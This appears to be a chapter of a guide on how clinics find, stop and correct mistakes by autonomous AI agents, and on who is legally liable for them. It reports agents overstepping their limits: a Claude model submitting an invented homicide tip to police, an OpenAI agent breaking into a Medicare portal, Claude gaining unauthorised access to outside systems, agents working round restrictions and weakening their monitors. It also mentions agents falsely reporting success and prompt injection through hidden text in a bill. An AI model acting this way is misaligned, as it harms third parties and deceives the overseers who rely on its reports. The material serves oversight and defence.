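The physician who signs 400 renewals a day lets about three wrong ones through, and when an agent acts alone, nobody reviews the action first. So some mistakes will take effect despite the safeguards. The clinic then has to find them, work out who else they affected, and correct what it can.

### Where mistakes enter

An agent can go wrong at any point between reading its input and reporting what it did, and no single check covers all of these points.

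| Mistake | Example | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image or speech | On the phone, the agent hears "fifteen" as "fifty" | A fixed rule that compares the dose with the last one dispensed |
| Missing or out-of-date record | A hospital stopped the drug last week, but its letter hasn't arrived | A person who reviews a sample with the full chart, or data on what later happened to patients |
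| Invented fact | The note says "no side effects", but the agent never asked | A second model that compares the note with the transcript |
| Wrong tool or value | The agent orders 900 tablets instead of 90, or cancels a visit instead of moving it | A fixed rule for the quantity, a complaint for the visit |
| Hostile instructions in material the agent reads | Hidden text in a bill gives a new account for payment | A fixed rule, enforced outside the model, against unknown accounts |
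| False report of success | The agent reports that it sent a renewal, but the pharmacy's system rejected it | A comparison of the agent's report with the pharmacy's record |

Fixed rules need almost no computing power and apply to every action, but they catch only errors that somebody anticipated. A rule will stop an order for 900 tablets but pass an order for 10 mg for a patient whose doctor cut the dose to 5 mg yesterday, because 10 mg is an ordinary dose and matches the last one dispensed.

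Comparing the agent's report with the actual record also covers every action. Each night, a program could match the agent's list of renewals against the pharmacy network's list of orders received. If the agent reports 48 renewals and the network shows 47 orders, of which 46 match, two patients are waiting for tablets that nobody ordered, and one order, possibly a duplicate, reached a pharmacy without appearing in the report. The comparison would also catch the error described earlier, in which clinical agents wrote a prescription into a note but never placed the order. It can't show whether an order that went through was the right one.

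Complaints are free to collect, but they come mainly from people annoyed by a mistake. A patient will phone if a visit disappears from the calendar, but has no reason to phone when the system wrongly renews a prescription, because he gets the tablets he asked for.

Data on outcomes, such as hospital admissions, can reveal mistakes that leave no other trace, but only if there are many mistakes or the harm is unusual. Suppose the AI system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, five are wrong, and one wrong renewal in ten puts the patient in hospital. That adds an average of half an admission a month. If about 20 of the 1,000 patients would have gone into hospital anyway, admissions will vary by four or five from month to month by chance, and nobody will notice the increase. To find mistakes caused by missing records, it is therefore better to have a person compare a sample of renewals with charts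 from the patients' other doctors.

### Twenty steps in a row

A referral or a renewal can easily take an agent 20 steps. If each step works 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them work is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So in about 18 tasks out of 100, at least one step fails. This is the pass^k calculation applied to the steps within one task instead of repeated attempts at it. For the task to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 steps.

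Checks during a task help considerably. If the agent or a rule catches half of the failed steps and the agent then gets them right, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5% and the whole task succeeds 90% of the time. Failures that produce an error message are the easiest to catch. The agent can try again when the scheduling system rejects a booking, for example. But if it opens the wrong patient's record, the system shows no error and the remaining steps go ahead.

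*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, warns that an error by one agent can pass through several others until nobody can trace it to a single component. An agent's persistent memory may also amplify errors, according to *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent that stored "no known allergies" for the wrong patient could reuse that entry at every prescription renewal. The evidence for this is thin, since only 12 of the 58 sources in the second review dealt with agents in the strict sense.

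The calculation gives every step equal weight, but misspelling a greeting does far less harm than mixing up patients. A clinic that can run only two or three checks should put one right after the agent identifies the patient and another just before the order goes out.

### When a second model agrees with the mistake

A second model can review every case, which no clinic could afford to pay a doctor to do. Doctronic promised that another language model would grade every conversation. The value of this check depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes from the first.

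Suppose a second model catches 80% of planted errors in tests. With five wrong renewals a month, the clinic might expect one to get through. But if three of the five are wrong because of a blood test that neither model has access to, the second model can't catch those three. It catches 80% of the other two, or 1.6 on average, which is 32% of all the errors, and the other 3.4 get through.

Two models can also make the same mistake when both have the evidence. Given a smudged label for lisinopril, both may output "10 mg" because that is a common dose. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so using different suppliers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hidden instructions that affect the first model may also affect the second. If the second model receives the first one's conclusion before the evidence, it may simply generate reasons to support it.

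The clinic can make the second reading more independent by giving the second model the original photograph and transcript but not the first model's answer. The earlier test of language models as judges supports this, because the judges found most of the faults only when they could see the evidence. Disagreement between the two models is a good reason to call a person, but agreement is weaker evidence that the reading is correct, especially when both models lack the same information.

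A model can also report that it lacks information, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures their "hallucination rate", which is how often they guess when they lack the correct answer. The October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

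| Model | Month of results | Guesses when it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

A model with a lower rate doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and Argon 48%. Out of 100 questions, Carbon would give about 5 wrong answers and decline 37, while Argon would give 2 and decline 50. A model that answered as many questions correctly as Carbon but guessed as often as GPT-6.2 Astra would give about 25 wrong answers and decline 17.

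If agents passed every question they declined to a person, one based on Argon would make the fewest mistakes but give people the most work. This is usually better for a prescription renewal system, because a doctor can clear an unnecessary referral in a minute or two but may never hear about a wrong guess.

These questions test what a model remembers. An agent that looks up the dose in a patient's record doesn't need to remember it, so 59% isn't an estimate of the share of renewals an agent would get wrong. The rate is more relevant when the search finds nothing and the agent still has a field to fill in.

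### How long a random sample takes to find a mistake

Suppose again that the AI system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5% of them are wrong. A doctor reviews a random 5% after they have gone out and never misses a mistake in the cases she reads. Five renewals a month are wrong, and each has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the doctor finds

1,000 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.25 mistakes a month

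That is one every four months on average, and by then about 20 wrong renewals have gone out.

After four months and 20 wrong renewals, the chance that she has found none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. After ten months and 50 wrong renewals, it is still 8%. Four months without a finding is therefore weak evidence that the system makes few errors. By the rule of three, 200 reviews that find no errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 1.5%, three times the real one.

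With a higher error rate, the doctor finds the first mistake sooner, but just as many patients have been affected by then. If a faulty update raised the rate from 0.5% to 5%, the doctor would find the first mistake after about 12 days instead of four months, but about 20 wrong renewals would still have gone out. Only a larger sample would reduce that number, to about ten if the doctor reviewed 10% of renewals. The last phase of the Utah agreement calls for reviews of 5–10% of renewals, so each mistake found there would stand for 10 to 20 that had occurred. If reviewers caught only 60% of the mistakes in the renewals they checked, as in the previous section's example, each one found would stand for 17 to 33.

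The doctor can find many more mistakes with the same 50 reviews if she knows which renewals are more likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the month's renewals have a warning sign, such as a recent hospital stay or a drug that requires blood tests, and three of the five mistakes are among them. She reviews 40 of those 100 and a random 10 of the other 900.

| How she spends 50 reviews | Mistakes found per month | Average wait for one | Wrong renewals by then |
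|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 0.25 | 4 months | 20 |
| 40 with a warning sign, 10 others | 1.22 | 25 days | 4 |

If the warning signs turned out to be useless, she would still find 0.25 mistakes a month, because the 100 flagged renewals would contain a tenth of the mistakes, like any other 100.

Targeted sampling means she checks fewer of the unflagged cases. Under random sampling, she would find one of the two mistakes among the unflagged 900 about every ten months. With only 10 reviews a month there, finding one would take nearly four years. A clinic that relies on targeted sampling should therefore review a larger random batch from time to time, especially after it changes the model or the drug list, when the old warning signs may no longer identify the right cases.

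Targeted reviews can make the overall error rate look too high. Finding 1.22 mistakes in 50 reviews would give an error rate of 2.4%, almost five times the real one. To estimate the rate for all renewals, the clinic has to calculate separate rates for the flagged and unflagged groups and weight each by the size of its group.

### Two mistakes that surfaced months later

The companies that build the most capable agents have also been slow to find out what those agents did. In both of the following cases, an agent that was not working for a customer took a real action that its developer discovered only by going back through old records.

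Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups unintended actions into four kinds, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through its form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

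According to Bot Mutiny, the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal details and making destructive submissions, but not from submitting forms in general. A second model could have found the invented sighting by comparing the tip with the page. A simpler safeguard would have been software that blocked all form submissions, or at least listed them for someone to read the next morning.

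The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so a complaint was unlikely. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing a local television station, reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found it in the site's records.

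Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the false tip poorly, since no instruction prohibited submitting the form. The company described the effects of all the cases as minimal. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring detects such behaviour.

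In the second case, an OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

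OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody there read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient-level records or personal information.

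| | False police tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 18 July | 19 June |
| The company found out | 28 September, after 72 days | By 12 August, within 54 days |
| The company told the agency concerned | 7 October, 9 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later |

Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of its 81 days. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of its 83 days without telling Australia, and that kind of delay is easier to fix than slow detection. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable", and *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the Australian government. A clinic can prepare to notify others quickly by keeping a list of whom to phone at each pharmacy, bank and laboratory its agent deals with, because an email to a general inbox may wait over a weekend.

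*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports two more cases that OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose for months. Such cases can't show how long agents' mistakes usually stay hidden, because nobody can count the ones still undiscovered.

A search of old logs can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude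 reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

This search was targeted sampling on a huge scale, with a model as the reviewer. It found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but the reviewer came from the same company and model family as the models it checked, so it may have shared some of their blind spots. The search also concentrated on break-ins, and the police tip, which did not involve a break-in, came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the results.

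### What the log has to hold

Both companies could investigate because they had kept months of records of their agents' actions. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would probably never have learned of the tip. An *audit log* records what the system saw, decided and did, in enough detail for somebody to reconstruct an action. A clinic should keep its log for longer than its slowest check takes to find a mistake, which may mean a year or more if that check covers a 5% sample.

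Suppose a patient who takes 10 mg of lisinopril receives 40 mg tablets. To find out why, the clinic needs more than the final order:

| What the log holds | In this case | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The input as it arrived | The photograph of the label | Whether the agent misread it |
| Each record the agent retrieved, and when | Pharmacy history from 9.14 a.m., showing 10 mg | Whether the record was out of date or the agent ignored it |
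| The versions of the model, instructions and drug list | An update from the day before | Which other renewals may have the same fault |
| Each tool call, with its exact values | An order for 90 tablets of 40 mg | Whether the agent sent what it reported |
| The other system's reply | Accepted, with an order number | Whether the order took effect, and how to cancel it |
| Any approval | The doctor's name, the time and the screen she saw | Whether she could have noticed |

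If the log held only the agent's summary, "renewed lisinopril as before", the investigator could not tell whether a label was misread or the record was wrong. An explanation the agent writes afterwards cannot replace a fuller log, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the error.

The clinic also uses the log to find other affected patients. When a doctor's sample turns up one wrong renewal, about 19 more may already have gone out. If staff can see from the log that the fault began with yesterday's update and affects labels photographed at an angle, they can check every renewal that fits. Because one detected error can lead staff to the rest of the group, even a slow sample is more useful than its detection rate suggests.

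Xie and colleagues list cryptographically secured logs among the proposed remedies. In a simple version, the software stores with each entry a hash of the one before, so if someone later alters an entry, it no longer matches its stored hash. Agents have sometimes weakened the systems that monitor them, so the log should also be kept on a separate system where the agent can't edit or delete anything. The log will contain photographs, conversations and test results, so the clinic has to restrict who can read it as carefully as it does for patients' records.

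In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) recommended comprehensive logging and continuous monitoring of an agent's behaviour, decisions and use of tools. Monitoring matters as much as logging. Anthropic had a complete record of the false tip for ten weeks before anyone acted on it.

### Stopping the agent

Once the clinic finds a serious fault, it has to prevent further wrong actions before it investigates. This means cutting off the agent's access, because a language model that is told to stop may misinterpret the message or not process it until the current task ends. Staff can revoke the agent's login to the pharmacy network, or the software that carries its tool calls can block them all.

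It helps if the clinic can stop one kind of action at a time. If the fault is in refunds, the clinic can withdraw the agent's permission to pay and let it keep sending reminders. If the only control shuts down everything, staff will hesitate to use it on a busy morning.

Cutting off the agent's access doesn't recall what it has already sent. Orders may be waiting in a queue and payments may be scheduled for next week, so the clinic has to hold those too. Some tasks will be half finished. For example, the agent may have cancelled a patient's old visit without booking the new one, and someone has to use the log to find every patient affected. Staff also need a way to handle prescription renewals by hand, or stopping the agent will leave patients without tablets.

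Speed matters most when the same fault repeats. In the earlier example, 3,000 people used the same trick to get $40 refunds over a weekend. Spread evenly over 48 hours, that costs the clinic $2,500 an hour. If a manager sees an alert at breakfast but doesn't find the password needed to stop the agent until lunch, the clinic loses over $10,000 in between. The clinic should decide in advance who may stop the agent at any hour, and practise stopping it.

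An automatic stop is faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts events into types) that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags one, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A clinic could do the same with simple rules, such as the daily limit on refunds described earlier. Some stops will be false alarms. One over refunds makes a few customers wait, but one that suspends renewals can leave patients without medicine, so that stop should send the requests to a doctor instead of holding them.

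### Reversing, compensating and treating

A booking is about the easiest action to reverse, because the clinic can cancel it. But cancelling doesn't recover the time a patient has lost. If the agent gave the man with suspected bowel cancer a slot nine weeks away and somebody notices in week five, the clinic can find him an earlier date, but he will already have waited five weeks.

A completed payment usually can't be reversed in this sense, but the clinic can *compensate* for it with a second action that cancels the effect of the first. If the agent pays the glove supplier's $1,512 bill twice, the supplier can send the extra money back or take it off the next order. Both payments stay in the accounts, and the clinic is short of $1,512 until then. Compensation depends on the other party's cooperation. A fraudster won't return the money, and the bank may be able to recover it only if the clinic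 reports the payment before the fraudster transfers the money elsewhere.

Nobody can reverse a dose that a patient has taken, and a refund doesn't compensate for a bleed. What the clinic can do is contact the patient, arrange tests and treat the harm. But a renewal passes through several stages before it reaches that point:

| When the clinic finds the wrong renewal | What it can still do |
|---|---|
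| Before the order leaves | Delete it |
| The pharmacy has the order, but the patient hasn't collected the tablets | Ask the pharmacist to cancel it |
| The tablets are at the patient's home | Phone and tell the patient not to take them |
| The patient has taken some | Check for harm and treat it |

Corrections can also go wrong. If the clinic discovered 20 wrong renewals and cancelled all 1,000 from that month to be safe, 980 patients could lose a medicine they need. Staff should cancel only the renewals that match the fault and confirm with each patient what to take instead. They should also fix the cause. If the agent stored the wrong dose in its memory, cancelling the order won't prevent the same error next month.

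Xie and colleagues also list the reversibility of AI actions among the proposed remedies. The clinic can make renewals easier to reverse by delaying them. A patient with ten days of tablets left loses nothing if the system holds the order until the next morning. Overnight, a second model can read the transcript and the software can query the pharmacy records again, and any order that fails these checks can still be deleted. Orders for patients about to run out would skip the hold.

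Waiting overnight wouldn't have helped the heart-failure patient whose high potassium result was unavailable to the system, because it would still have been unavailable in the morning. A monthly check of sampled cases might not have reached this one until after the patient had finished the tablets. For a drug like that, the clinic has to get the laboratory result before it sends the order.

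## Who answers for a wrong action

Some wrong actions leave a loss that nobody can undo. Suppose the heart-failure patient from the Utah example, whose high potassium result went to an old phone number, takes the tablets the AI system renewed. Three weeks later his heartbeat becomes irregular and he spends four days in hospital, which costs him $40,000 in bills and lost pay. Suppose also that hidden text in a supplier's bill causes the clinic's payment agent to change the supplier's bank account on file and send $1,512 to a fraudster.

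The patient and the clinic will both want somebody to be accountable, which can mean four different things:

| | The harmful renewal | The mistaken payment |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened | The company checks its log to see which records the system had | The clinic finds the hidden text and the changed account in its log |
| Correct it | Doctors stop the drug and treat him, and the company looks for other patients with missing blood tests | The clinic asks its bank to recall the money, restores the old account and withdraws the agent's permission to edit it |
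| Pay for it | The $40,000 comes from the company, a doctor, an insurer or the patient himself | The clinic still owes the supplier, so it loses $1,512 unless it can recover the money |
| Face discipline | A licensing board can act against a doctor, and the state can end the pilot | The clinic can discipline whoever gave the agent that permission, or drop the software vendor |

Explanation, correction, compensation and discipline can each happen without the others. A company may explain and correct everything but pay nothing, or its insurer may pay while nobody faces discipline. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* instead divides responsibility into professional, ethical, organisational, regulatory and legal kinds. That division helps establish who had a duty, but an injured patient also needs to know what each duty would get him.

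### Five parties to one renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient can complain about a named clinician who has a licence, answers to a board and carries malpractice insurance. In an August 2026 article, Jaiswal and colleagues contrast this with automated renewal, where, according to Nonalgorithmic, responsibility is spread across the developer, a contracted physician, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient.

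The developer, Doctronic, had the most control. It designed a system that renews a drug known to raise potassium but doesn't check the patient's potassium level. The patient's lawyer would argue that a careful company would have asked for the test result or sent the case to a doctor.

The contracted physician may have reviewed an earlier batch of requests and never seen this one. A malpractice claim normally requires that the doctor owed a duty to this patient, and a physician who never saw the request would deny owing one. In the pilot's first phase, a doctor would have approved the order, and a court would ask whether a reasonable doctor would have wanted the blood result first.

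A doctor's involvement can also protect the developer. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* explains the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a US drug or device maker that adequately warns the prescriber doesn't also have to warn the patient. The doctrine may cover a developer whose software only advises a doctor. If the AI sends the order itself, the developer can hardly rely on a doctor to pass on its warnings.

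The state approved the pilot, but Utah law generally makes it immune from lawsuits over licensing and approval decisions. The pharmacist saw that the order came from AI and could have questioned it, but courts rarely hold pharmacists liable for correctly filling a prescription that looks valid, as this one did. A pharmacy in another state would also have to consider whether the renewal was valid at all. The law firm Quarles raises this question in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* about states that haven't addressed AI prescribing.

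The patient answered truthfully and accepted the terms of service. A jury might still blame him a little for not updating his phone number.

The hospital is a sixth party in this example, because it sent a dangerous result to an old number and didn't follow it up. In Utah, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury put 60% on Doctronic, 30% on the hospital and 10% on the patient, he could recover $24,000 from the company and $12,000 from the hospital. If he sued only the company, he would get only $24,000. Spreading responsibility over many parties therefore takes the patient more time and reduces what he recovers.

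### What Utah waived and what it kept

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* waives enforcement only by the state's licensing division. As long as Doctronic follows the agreement, the division will not pursue it for unlicensed practice over prescriptions its AI renews. The division also will not discipline a doctor who has no contact with the patient and relies on the AI only as the named prescriber.

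Under this second waiver, the division cannot discipline a doctor whose name appears on thousands of orders the doctor never read. Oddly, the waiver may not cover a doctor who reviews and approves an order, because that doctor has arguably done more than lend a name. It would be unfair to discipline someone for decisions a machine made, but once advance review ends, there may be no individual whom the division can discipline for a bad renewal.

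*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) says that in arrangements like Utah's, the AI acts and the clinician bears the liability. The consumer group Public Citizen similarly argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that clinicians remain professionally liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. Both are right that a doctor can still be sued, but the agreement protects the named prescriber as well as the company from discipline.

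The agreement expressly preserves the legal remedies of anyone harmed by the AI, so the patient can still sue. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The division can act if the company breaks the terms and has no adequate plan to fix the breach. Doctronic must cover claims against the division and the Office that arise from its work.

However, the agreement makes it harder for the patient to get an explanation, because it frees the AI service from the usual telehealth duty to create, keep and provide each patient's medical record. Doctronic promised to log every decision point, so an account of the renewal should exist. But the patient may have to bring a claim before he can see that account, even though he may need it to judge whether he has a claim.

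### The disclaimers and the $200 cap

Doctronic (2024) told users in its March 2024 terms that its service was "frequently incorrect" and did not practise medicine. That warning was fair for a chatbot that helped people prepare to see a doctor, but it would be strange for a service that sends orders to pharmacies.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) found similar language when it reviewed the terms during the pilot. Its May memorandum quoted a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would exceed $200 only for a patient with more than 50 renewals, so the man with $40,000 in losses could recover at most $200.

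A cap like this also weakens the company's reason to prevent mistakes. The $5 check in the earlier example catches half of all wrong renewals. With the cap, it would pay for itself only if more than 5% of renewals were wrong. If the company had to cover the patient's $20,000 loss, that threshold would fall to 0.05%.

The Office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed removing the malpractice clause, deleting the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and no longer applying the cap to renewals.

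Doctronic has since rewritten its terms, making at least some of the changes the state wanted. One version of its *Terms of Service*, apparently from partway through the rewriting, exempted the Utah service from two provisions the state had criticised. One required users to have a doctor promptly review the AI's output, and the other concerned having a primary care physician. The current *Terms of Service* has a separate article for renewals that overrides the general terms where the two conflict.

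It is less clear whether the malpractice clause and the damages cap still apply to renewals. On 31 August, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported a cap and a denial of the physician–patient relationship, but they may have used an older version of the terms. The article on the Utah service is a starting point for patients with a claim.

The current terms call the service "physician-authorized". That description fits the first phase, when a doctor approves every order, and would make it hard for the company to deny a doctor's involvement. It would poorly describe orders that go out without a doctor seeing them first.

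Patients who don't opt out also agree to individual arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. Arbitration can be quicker than a lawsuit, but it usually produces no public ruling that later patients can use. A court might refuse to enforce a cap or waiver of this kind. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), which doesn't bind Utah's courts, California's Supreme Court struck down a hospital's requirement that patients give up negligence claims, partly because sick people can't bargain over such terms.

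### Insurance for a system that acts

Nonalgorithmic reports that Doctronic carries malpractice insurance. This makes the company more likely to be able to pay a large award, but liability insurance generally covers only what the insured legally owes. If a court upheld the $200 cap, the insurer would owe no more than the company did.

Sarangi and Datta note that doctors' malpractice policies and companies' product policies each cover part of an AI accident and leave uncertainty where they meet. They propose insuring the whole workflow, with premiums that depend on how much authority the AI has and whether a person can realistically intervene. A clinic whose doctor reviews every renewal would pay a different premium from one whose doctor reviews 5%. Insurers could also require local testing, complete logs and incident reports. Sarangi and Datta warn that this could make insurance unaffordable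 for poorer hospitals. Insurers would also need claims data that hardly exist yet.

Doctors need protection from liability both when they use AI and when they ignore it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* explains that a physician who carelessly follows a flawed recommendation can face a malpractice claim, just as they can for misreading a test. If an AI tool becomes part of the standard of care, a physician who ignores its correct advice could also face a claim.

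Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from businesses' general liability policies. The clinic should check whether its policies contain such an exclusion, and whether its crime or cyber insurance covers a payment that its own software made.

### The federal drug regulator and the bill to let AI prescribe

Utah can't waive federal law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease. Congress exempted some tools that advise professionals, if the professional can check the reasoning behind the advice. A system that renews a prescription without a doctor doesn't fit that exemption easily.

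Doctronic's executives consider the AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency said in July that it had authorised no AI chatbots, and has indicated that it plans a hands-off approach. Public Citizen quotes an article warning that "nothing will happen" if the FDA doesn't act against Doctronic.

Utah allowed the pilot, but a pharmacy that fills an AI renewal could still be breaking federal law if the renewal isn't a valid prescription. Federal law requires a licensed practitioner to prescribe these drugs, and a drug dispensed without a valid prescription counts as "misbranded". Gerke, Parikh and Cohen raised this problem in the New England Journal of Medicine, and Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* summarises their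 article.

H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would remove this obstacle by letting AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in January 2025, after an earlier version in 2023. The bill's text requires authorisation by both the state and the FDA, although *The Clinician's Veto* describes the requirement as authorisation by either one. Utah's waiver alone would therefore not be enough, and *The Clinician's Veto* reports that the FDA has cleared no autonomous prescribing service. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

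The bill would settle whether an AI may prescribe, but not who pays when it prescribes wrongly. An AI practitioner has no savings or insurance of its own.

Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have proposed licences for AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. A licence would at least restore a form of discipline, because it could be suspended. Suspension would stop all of a service's prescription renewals at once, whereas suspending a doctor's licence stops only one doctor. The company would lose its income from those renewals, and thousands of patients could be left looking for another way to get their tablets.

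### How software can bind a firm

In law, an *agent* is a person or organisation that agrees to act for somebody else, the *principal*, and owes them duties such as loyalty. Software can't agree to anything, owe duties or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

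A firm can be bound by what its software does. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed the terms. New York has its own law on electronic records. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

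Suppose the clinic's agent orders 2,000 boxes of gloves instead of 200, for $16,800 instead of $1,680. The clinic can't get out of the contract on the grounds that no employee approved the order. It might get out of it if the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the order was a mistake, for example because the clinic had never bought more than 250 boxes.

Deciding what a firm "knew" is harder when both sides use software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), two trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and intended, and refused to undo the trades. That approach works for a program whose rules somebody wrote, but is harder to apply to a language model because there may be no programmer who considered such a trade.

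*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known case about a firm's chatbot. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly said Moffatt could apply for the discount after travelling, although it linked to a page with the correct rule. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. The British Columbia tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

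The reasoning extends easily to an agent that acts, but the decision carries limited weight. It came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts, and it concerned careless information rather than an action the chatbot took.

The vendor of a software system, unlike the software itself, can be a legal agent of its customers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 the court let the age claims proceed on behalf of a larger group. These were preliminary rulings under employment law, but they suggest that a vendor can't always leave responsibility with its customers.

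The clinic's bank will probably not refund the $1,512, because the instruction came from the clinic's own system with valid credentials. The fraudster's bank can generally rely on the account number unless it knows that the name doesn't match. If the fraudster sent the bill from the supplier's hacked email, a court might make the supplier bear some of the loss for poor security.

### When a customer's own agent overspends

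Consumers have more protection than businesses. Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers in the United States, consumers can recover most or all of an unauthorised payment if they report it promptly. A payment is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

The rule's official commentary covers a customer who gives a card to a relative who then spends more than agreed. The customer bears the loss until she tells the bank that the relative may no longer make payments. If the same reasoning applied to AI agents, a customer who let one use her account would have little protection against its mistakes. The shoe example from the payments section shows how the answer may vary:

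| What happens | Is the payment unauthorised? |
|---|---|
| The agent buys $199 trainers within her limits, but she can't run in them | Almost certainly not |
| The agent spends $230 although her limit is $200 | Uncertain; the commentary on relatives counts against her, but a limit that the wallet knew about and failed to enforce helps her |
| A shop's hidden text leads the agent to pay a fraudster | Uncertain; she never agreed to the payment, but her own agent made it |

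With a credit card, she is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but the rules also count implied or apparent authority as authorisation, which makes it easier to treat an agent's purchase as authorised. The rules also let her dispute goods that never arrived or weren't what the shop agreed to deliver, but this doesn't help with the trainers, because the shop sent what the agent ordered. She would have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

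A signed payment mandate would help show what she had authorised, but it wouldn't settle whether the law treats an agent like a relative with her card. No US court appears to have decided this. In a related case in March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent in customers' Amazon accounts, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court put the order on hold the same month.

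The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation E, could settle the matter by amending its commentary. The fairest rule would probably hold the customer responsible for purchases within her limits and the company that failed to enforce a limit responsible for anything beyond it. Unlike the company that wrote the wallet's software, she can't inspect it.

### What European and Californian law requires

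Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Under Article 26, whoever deploys the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave a physician 72 seconds for each renewal would have trouble showing that it had met that duty.

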